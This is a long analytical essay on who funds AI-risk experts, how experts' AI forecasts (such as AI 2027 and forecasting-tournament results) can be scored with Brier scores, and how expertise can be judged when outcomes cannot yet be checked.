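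Bak-Coleman and the critics in Politico also expect the money to cause different errors. He worries that evaluators will be too lenient with AI companies, while they worry that donors' experts are too frightened of AI. Both fears could be right if the experts present AI as terrifying and today's leading companies as the right people to manage it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described their message to Congress as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". An official can check whether this description fits a given expert by looking at what the expert recommends. It does not fit someone who calls for a ban on the companies' next models.

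### Money from AI shares

The next donors may be the AI companies' shareholders. Before Anthropic's share listing in November 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, the total would be $37 billion, which Berger rounds to $40 billion. He points out that this would be less than 10% of all American giving, and only some of it would go to AI safety.

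KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, separately from its founders' promises to give away most of their own. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) included an estimate that this stake would be worth about $100 billion if investors valued the company at $2 trillion. The Associated Press valued the company at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, which would make the stake worth nearly $88 billion.

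Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices. Grantmakers have noticed this too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked colleagues how likely the companies were to lose 80% of their value within two years, and one suggested 10% or more. Chen suspects that long-standing donors such as Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. If an evaluator's findings led a government to shut down a leading company, the whole field could therefore lose funding, including the evaluator. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But the share listing cannot explain opinions that people held before it.

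Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported in October that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was funding reporting on AI. If the same donors pay both a researcher and a reporter who quotes that researcher, the quotation is weaker evidence that someone independent found the researcher worth hearing.

### What the companies pay for

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known criticism of industry funding. It compares large technology companies with tobacco companies. From 1954, American cigarette makers responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer partly by funding their own research. Abdalla and Abdalla identify four benefits that both industries could gain from funding academics: a responsible public image, influence over universities' events and decisions, influence over the questions that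 scientists study, and a way to find sympathetic academics. They examined computer science departments at four leading universities. Of the professors working on AI ethics whose funding they could trace, 58% had received money from large technology companies.

The sample was only a few dozen people, and being paid does not prove that they were biased. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because internal documents later proved that cigarette companies had known about dangers they publicly denied, whereas several AI companies announce the dangers themselves. The comparison is strongest on how funders influence which questions researchers study. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for instance, the AI company Thinking Machines offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service, for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. The company had just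 released two such models. A researcher who accepts may do excellent work and reach any conclusion, but will probably not be studying whether companies should release such models at all.

Two months after its investigation of Horizon, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The arrangement resembled Horizon's, except that these companies had a direct commercial interest in the laws under discussion.

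Most of the political money goes to candidates, not experts. Leading the Future, the campaign against AI regulation that Greg Brockman has supported, is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it began in 2025 with more than $100 million from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, so the launch figure probably included pledges that donors never paid. The PAC spent $8.2 million against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. He lost, but the winner also favours strict federal regulation.

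Hashim and Irwin, who openly criticize Leading the Future, describe several groups on the other side. One announced $4 million in spending, and another, Public First, gave $3 million to a group supporting a Californian advocate of AI safety laws. Anthropic backs Public First, so both campaigns are using AI company money.

Which side has more money depends on what the money is for. The grants in the table, made over nine years, total about twice what Leading the Future announced for one election. Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2023, more than 60 times the table's total, though much of that paid for computers. But few companies pay outsiders to study catastrophe full time, and Coefficient Giving pays many people to do so. A journalist who calls a typical AI researcher is therefore more likely to reach someone with industry ties, while one who calls a nonprofit's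 full-time specialist in AI catastrophe is more likely to reach someone funded by Moskovitz and Tuna.

### The UN panel's donors

The UN's scientific panel on AI named four donors in its preliminary report of July 2026: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the founder of eBay. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel did not say how much each donor gave, whether they gave money or other help, or what conditions they set. They recommend pooling contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work. They also recommend separating the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own policy aims.

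Tucker and his co-authors also ask why the report focused so much on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and so little on harm from existing systems. They say this focus matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they do not question those members' integrity. If they are right, the UN's choice of members may explain the focus better than its choice of donors. Three of the four donors are governments with no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

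In Byline Times, Nafeez Ahmed made the stronger accusation that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. The panel's list of donors does not establish such ties, but readers cannot rule them out from the July report because it omits the amounts donated and the members' declarations. The UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest, but that does not show that anyone changed a finding because of them.

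Tech Policy Press published the criticism by Tucker and his co-authors, which attacked the independence of a panel that the Omidyar Network supports. Beneath the article, Tech Policy Press disclosed that it had also received grants from the network, so a grant does not always lead the recipient to side with the donor.

### Which claims hold up

Donors did pay for many of the experts' posts, which is how new subjects usually begin. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the early research in molecular biology, and one of its officers named the field, but this funding did not make the biologists wrong. The claim that funders created the experts also fails for some of the most influential people in the debate, such as Hinton and Bengio, who made their reputations with research on neural networks that began decades before Open Philanthropy existed.

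Money also gave some people and groups influence, particularly junior staff and new organisations. Without grants, Redwood would not have been available to investigate OpenAI's agents, and few senators would have had a specialist in AI risk on hand. Open Philanthropy's money helped the Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million a few months before it published the 2023 statement on extinction, but the statement became famous because of who signed it. Nobody has shown that the fellows or think tanks caused Congress to write any law differently.

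There is some evidence that funders selected people for their conclusions, but less than critics suggest. The 2022 document shows that shared interests counted. But Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 project that gave half its places to sceptics, and *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* was one of the winners of the AI risk essay contest it ran that year. Still, funding a sceptic's forecast or essay costs much less than funding a sceptic's career, and most of the long-term posts have gone to organisations that treat the danger as serious.

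The claim that experts would think differently without the money has the least support. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Coefficient became interested in AI only about ten years ago. So donors did not invent the idea, but most of the people who now work on it started after the funding did, and without it some of them might have become software engineers and never thought about extinction.

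The source of the money matters because people whom a funder chose for sharing its view are not independent judges of that view. The view can still be true, and worry about AI may have attracted donors because it was reasonable. Any experiments these people run can also add a great deal, because others can check them without trusting the donor.

Funders could test whether their fellowships make people more worried about AI risk by comparing applicants who narrowly won one with those who narrowly missed, as researchers did with the Dutch science grants. If the two groups were equally worried five years later, the funders had selected people who were already worried, and the fellowship had not added to their worry. If the winners were much more worried, the fellowship had probably changed their minds. This could be because they had spent five years with anxious colleagues or because they had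 seen better evidence.

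## Checking predictions, and whether reputations respond to them

Grant records can show who funded an expert's career, but not whether the expert is right. Claims about the next few years of AI can be checked more directly by writing down what people predicted and comparing it with what happened. This requires only patience and some rules fixed in advance, not technical training.

### Building a track record

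A fair score for a commentator counts every dated prediction they made in a fixed set of places, such as all their interviews in one year. Counting only the famous ones is misleading, because people mostly remember triumphs and embarrassments. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists only forecasts that failed or are still open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), also anonymous, includes successes but covers "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026, five of its eleven forecasts had come due, and only one of those was correct. That result is a poor guide to AI forecasters in general, because loud predictions tend to be extreme.

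The scorer then has to discard claims that can't be proved wrong by any particular date. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one such claim, because it could be refuted only after somebody builds a superintelligence. It may be true, but it can't count for or against them yet.

For the claims that remain, the scorer should decide what counts as success, ideally before anyone knows the outcome. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* casts doubt on the forecast and tries to restate it in a checkable form. The deadline is close, and without such a restatement two honest readers could look at the same models and disagree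 about whether Anthropic was right.

The usual measure for forecasts that give probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore worsen their score on average if they state more or less confidence than they have.

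Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because anyone can get close to zero by predicting sunrises.

### How the 2022 tournament's forecasters did

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters the same questions. Four of the questions that have come due were about AI benchmarks: the International Mathematical Olympiad, a set of competition problems called MATH, a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The table scores each group by the probability it gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

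| Result achieved | Specialists' probability | Brier score | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.58 | | 0.82 |

Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time. The specialists were less wrong, but this may not be because they understood AI better. On green technology, specialists again expected faster change than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, against the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever technology they study, which makes their forecasts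 more accurate when progress is fast.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups on the 38 questions that have fallen due. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's.

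Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to participants' estimates of long-run risk. But the accuracy measure combines questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons, hydrogen and other subjects, so it cannot show whether people who were right about AI were more worried about it. The table suggests they may have been, since the specialists also gave much higher estimates of extinction, but it compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways.

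### Fame and accuracy

Most people whom journalists quote never enter a forecasting tournament. The psychologist Philip Tetlock persuaded 284 such experts to make forecasts he could score. They all earned a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. From the 1980s to 2003 they gave him more than 82,000 probability estimates, mostly on whether something, such as a country's growth rate, would rise, fall or stay about the same.

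Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, predicted more accurately than the experts. Specialists were hardly better at predicting events in their own field than experts from other fields were. Experts who interpreted everything through one big idea did worse than those who combined many small ideas and doubted their own conclusions, especially on long-range questions. The experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. One likely reason is that confident people with one idea are easier to quote than people who qualify their claims.

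If audiences had been punishing inaccuracy, the most prominent of Tetlock's experts should have been the best calibrated, and they weren't. This doesn't mean that a famous person is usually wrong, and the result may not hold for AI, since Tetlock's experts discussed elections and economies.

Scoring predictions can find good forecasters whom nobody had heard of. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes a four-year competition that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers, picked out the most accurate 2% as the original superforecasters, and put them in teams, which beat the intelligence agencies' own analysts. The superforecasters' habits of mind mattered more to their accuracy than expertise in the subject.

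A reputation often rests on one spectacular success instead of a long record. The management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang explain why that is risky in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). Extreme events are rare, so careful forecasters seldom predict them. People who do often overreact to weak evidence, and they make many extreme predictions, a few of which come true. Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists, where the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record.

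Suppose, for example, that a market crashes once in 20 years. A careful forecaster gives a crash a 5% chance every year, while a bold one gives it 90% in ten of the years, including the year of the crash, and 5% in the others. The bold forecaster will be famous for predicting the crash, but has a worse Brier score, 0.37 against the careful forecaster's 0.05.

The same caution applies to people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who did, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A reader would also need to see his other forecasts to judge how much credit he deserves.

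### Forecasts about AI that have fallen due

Confident forecasts of general AI are nearly as old as the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they were nowhere near that. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, which is a good reason to look for the original source of a forecast before grading the person who made it.

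The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists this as falsified. But if Good meant a 55% chance, the forecast did not fail badly. Its Brier score is 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

Some predicted dates for disaster have also passed. The researcher Ben Garfinkel recounts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that in 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity to arrive by 2010, which it did not. Yudkowsky abandoned that view long ago, and a forecast made at that age is weak evidence about his judgement now, but a complete record of his predictions would include it.

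In 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He added that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. The advice was wrong, as the growing number of American radiologists shows, but the claim about performance is harder to grade because "do better" could refer to reading images or to the whole job. AI Forecast Ledger lists the prediction as "Radiologists obsolete", which Hinton did not say, and marks it missed. A scorer in 2016 could have settled the matter by asking whether hospitals would let software issue final readings without a doctor by 2021, and the answer would have been no.

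The other three predictions that the website counts as misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year, and it is debatable whether a prediction worded with "may" can be wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was already true at Anthropic and some other companies, although it was clearly not true of all the code in the world. His original wording did not specify whose code he meant.

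Claims that progress would soon stall have done worse. The psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Earlier that year, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A year later, GPT-4 could answer questions about situations like this. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

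Marcus's specific forecasts have held up better than his headlines. He predicted that by the end of 2024 there would be either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. He has argued that much of the later progress came from combining language models with other techniques, as he had recommended. That is partly true, but a reader of the 2022 essay would not have expected this much progress by any method.

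Many people besides the sceptics expected too little of AI. In October 2026, Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared recent forecasts with what had happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem like the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

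Todd's account is more persuasive because it includes forecasts he got wrong. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. But people had long accused him of believing industry hype, so he had a reason to look for evidence that the hype was justified.

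Forecasters underestimated AI progress on some measures and overestimated it on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one large underestimate among its benchmark questions, on a cybersecurity test where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. On a test of fixing software bugs, the same forecasters predicted a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual best was 81%.

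Some forecasters have admitted error before their dates arrived. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a November article in Defense One, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Nobody can score the forecast yet, so the revision shows that Sentinel is willing to change its mind, not that the new date is better.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

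The best-documented series of revisions comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and described AI surpassing humans during 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Lifland lists both men's past forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. The table gives each man's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived.

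| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Neither man's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when they published *AI 2027*. The scenario used roughly the year they thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians because each also thought AGI might take decades. Newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* later compared that year with the new medians, which exaggerated the change in their forecasts. The authors could have prevented much of this confusion, and Lifland accepts that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

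In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI system could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That estimate rested partly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

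They treated that estimate as a failure of their own model. They calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible.

A good forecaster changes a forecast when the evidence changes, so frequent revision is not in itself a fault. But people who know which way their next revision will go should make it now. Lifland's medians moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been one in 16, so he may have been reacting too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly thinks people should have made many of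 the November revisions months earlier. He puts the probability of an AI system that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the original *AI 2027* forecasts, found that nearly all of the well-known forecasters it looked at moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They were following the same news and often one another, so when several experts move their dates earlier at once, their revisions are close to a single piece of evidence.

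The scenario also contains smaller predictions that anyone can check now. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had described, and later raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they had predicted, while scores on a coding test rose more slowly. They had an incentive to grade themselves generously, but they published the spreadsheet and preferred the less flattering of two ways of averaging the results. On this evidence, they overestimated the speed of progress but were still more accurate than most people who commented on their work.

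### Whether misses cost anyone their standing

There is only anecdotal evidence about how a failed prediction affects a commentator's reputation. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, but both received the Turing Award in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. Hinton won his Nobel Prize three years after his five-year deadline for radiology passed. None of these prizes was for forecasting, so the committees had no reason to consider the failed predictions. But officials and journalists then treated the prizes as reasons to listen to the winners' later forecasts.

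Critics of AI have kept their standing too. The US Senate invited Marcus to testify alongside Altman in May 2023, 14 months after Marcus published his essay about a wall. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast did not stop his book from becoming a bestseller, with praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). Most of the book's readers had probably never heard of the forecast.

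The AI 2027 forecasters lost some credibility when they moved their dates later. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* describes the anger of Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who felt they had misled him. Krishnan was reacting to a revised forecast rather than a failed one, since 2027 had not arrived. Forecasters will learn to keep their revisions private, or to stop revising, if officials punish them for revising in public.

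Kokotajlo's career is weaker evidence than it looks that a good record earns a reputation. In August 2021 he published a description of AI's next five years that turned out to be unusually accurate, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that OpenAI hired him a year later. Most of his predictions had not yet come due by then, so OpenAI must have hired him mainly for his reasoning or his connections. Even after the predictions proved accurate, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, joined Kokotajlo on a podcast in the hope that "my celebrity" would make people pay attention to him.

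To get better evidence than anecdotes, researchers could score a few hundred dated forecasts by AI commentators, then compare how often newspapers quoted each person in the year before and the year after a forecast fell due. If accuracy matters to reporters, people who were right should gain quotes relative to equally famous people who were wrong.

### Why reputations may not move

Vague wording protects many forecasters. If the AI agents Altman described had transformed every office in 2025, people would have remembered his sentence as a prediction. The agents did not do that, and his defenders can point to the word "may".

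A forecaster can also change the date and keep the rest of the prediction. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed often said they were right except about the timing, that the event had nearly happened, or that something unforeseeable had intervened. These explanations are sometimes true. AI 2027 makes its forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, which is reasonable, and OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits that might count as such a slowdown. But unless AI 2027's authors say beforehand how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast, they and their critics can disagree about whether it failed.

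Audiences that share a commentator's view have little reason to check the commentator's predictions. A newsletter reader who already thinks AI is overrated will remember that a chatbot could not count the letters in a word, while a reader who fears AI will remember that it won an Olympiad medal. Both can watch the same events for years and become more confident in the writer they already agreed with.

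Large groups can be wrong without anyone's reputation suffering. The researchers who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, for example, answered anonymously. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put the median date for AGI in the early 2050s and now also looks much too slow. Readers can hold the mistake against her because her name is on the forecast, but she also made it possible to find by publishing her full reasoning.

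Above all, hardly anybody checks whether experts' predictions came true. Newspapers publish corrections for misspelled names, but not when a prediction they quoted from an expert turns out to be wrong five years later.

### How much one miss should count

A single miss is usually weak evidence against a forecaster. When a forecaster correctly gives events an 80% chance, about one in five won't happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competent forecasters miss 30% of claims of a certain kind and incompetent ones miss 50%. One miss then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which lowers the probability that a forecaster is competent from 50% to 38%. Five independent misses would lower it to 7%.

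Errors that share a cause are much weaker evidence about a forecaster's skill than independent errors. The tournament's forecasters got four AI questions wrong, but all four errors probably came from one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve.

How confident experts were when they were wrong matters more than how often they were wrong. If competent people are wrong about 2% of the things they call impossible and overconfident people are wrong about 20%, one such error lowers the probability that someone is competent from 50% to 9%. LeCun's remark about GPT-5000 and Hinton's "completely obvious" are both closer to this kind of error than to an ordinary miss. LeCun was wrong about what a model can learn from text, which bears on his present claim that such models understand too little to be dangerous. Hinton's error was about how quickly software would replace a profession,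 so it bears on his ideas about how institutions will respond to AI. Neither error is a reason to ignore either man's views on how neural networks learn.

An official who cannot judge new evidence directly has to choose whose account of 2027 to believe, and past forecasts are among the few things that can help. Mowshowitz writes that past predictive failures are not what is important, because "what matters is what happens next", which is sound advice for someone who can judge the new evidence. Forecasts for the end of 2026 can already be compared with progress so far. In the spring, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AI models to complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by December, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to Todd, models had reached three hours by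 April.

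## Judging expertise when the outcome cannot yet be checked

By the end of this month anyone will be able to check a forecast about which software tasks AI models can complete, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, including the people who appoint, honour and quote specialists on that risk. Their choices could still reflect more than fame, because competent specialists may differ from incompetent ones in ways that careful people can notice before any catastrophe.

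### The case that recognition is only popularity

A football club that signs bad players loses matches, and its scouts eventually lose their jobs. A committee that honours the wrong specialist on AI catastrophe faces no similar consequence. Until a catastrophe happens, a committee that picks people who understand the danger looks no more successful than one that picks people who only sound as if they do. The second committee may even look better, because the people it picks give better interviews.

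Experts can be poor judges of one another even when right answers exist. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops with 123 specialists in health, biosecurity and ecology. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to answer factual questions from their field. In some workshops, they first heard each person speak for about a minute. They agreed closely about who the experts were, with a correlation of 0.85 between people's self-ratings and their colleagues' ratings of them.

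But the ratings did not reliably predict who came closest to the truth. After the participants discussed the questions, the correlation between reputation and accuracy averaged only about 0.2 across the workshops and was not statistically significant in any of them. With 13 to 25 people per group answering at most ten questions, a modest correlation could easily go undetected, so reputation among colleagues may predict accuracy somewhat, though much less than the colleagues believed.

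Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe cannot yet be checked against outcomes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that neither past cases nor theory supports these estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from a huge asteroid, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur. No such theory covers technological progress and governments' reactions to it. The only remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record on other questions.

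Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare dangers can hardly be detected from their track record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another standard measure, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

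Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both in nearly the same way, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. That is still far more than the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, but collecting that many is not hopeless. The lack of similar cases is the more serious objection, since someone could be excellent at forecasting rare floods and bankruptcies and know nothing about AI.

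The same objections apply to low estimates. If nobody can estimate the risk, the superforecasters' 0.38% deserves no more trust than the specialists' 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on people who cite high estimates to justify restricting AI. That is a reasonable principle about when governments may limit freedom, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

People deciding whom to treat as an expert may also have no established body of specialists to consult. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *AI Timelines* in 2021 that no field of experts studied when AI would transform the world, and that no obvious job or credential made someone an expert on it. He compared relying only on AI researchers for these forecasts to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Both groups, he argued, know part of the answer,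 but forecasting is a different activity from building things.

Five years later a field exists, but it is small. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, found few independent models of when advanced AI will arrive and few people building them. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions in which experts' answers were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from past predictions that had failed. (AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting of the RAND report, under the direction of its human authors, so a byline is weaker evidence of expertise than it used to be.)

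Karnofsky thought people should not wait for a mature field, because that could take decades and because he hoped that making a claim prominent would attract anyone able to refute it. These are good reasons to act on weak evidence, but they don't show that anyone is an expert.

### Whether laypeople can use the usual signs

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that laypeople need expertise to apply any of Goldman's five kinds of evidence to a lasting dispute. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a conferrer's choices. A well-prepared debater can sound better than a real expert. Both sides of such a dispute have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of having a financial motive.

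Independence is also hard to judge, because good scientists constantly rely on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and an outsider cannot easily tell this healthy reliance from conformity. A record of success can also mislead. If a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads and the new ones work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. Similarly, a year without disaster does not show that an AI company's safeguards were necessary.

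Levy concludes that laypeople who pick the winner of such a dispute are doing something very like epistemic trespassing. In his view, people can use the five kinds of evidence only to extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts Hinton will tend to trust the people Hinton recommends, and a reader who trusts LeCun will end up trusting a different group.

Levy's argument is convincing when the choice is between Hinton and LeCun, but deciding how much a title is worth is easier. Admirers of either man can check whether a panel's announcement cited an earlier prize, or whether a dated forecast came true. They don't have to decide whether the panel was right to rely on the prize, because a copied judgement adds no evidence even when copying it was sensible. Levy also suggests that if track records could settle a long dispute, people would already have used them. That is less persuasive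 for AI, because hardly anyone has kept such records.

### Signs of competence that need no catastrophe

Thomas Grundmann points out that track records are of little use in history, mathematics and philosophy because those disciplines seldom make predictions. Historians can still recognise a good historian of ancient Rome, although nobody can go back to check. They look at whether the person knows the sources, deals fairly with awkward evidence and drops claims that others have refuted. People who confer expert status in AI risk could look for similar signs.

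Command of the evidence is the easiest part of expertise to test. In the classical model, organisers who need estimates of something unknown also ask the experts questions from the same field with known answers, then give more weight to those who did well. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that in 33 uses of the method, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. An expert is statistically accurate, roughly, if the truth falls within their stated ranges about as often as they said it would.

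In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke report that weighting experts by performance worked better than weighting them equally in 32 of 33 studies. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. The weighted estimates did less well on questions that had not been used to set the weights, and the true values of the unknown quantities were rarely available for comparison.

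Whoever confers expert status could adapt the method to AI risk by asking candidates to predict the results of safety tests that a company has run but not yet published. An unknown engineer might pass where famous people on both sides of the debate fail. Accurate predictions would show an understanding of today's models, which is part of what an expert on catastrophe needs.

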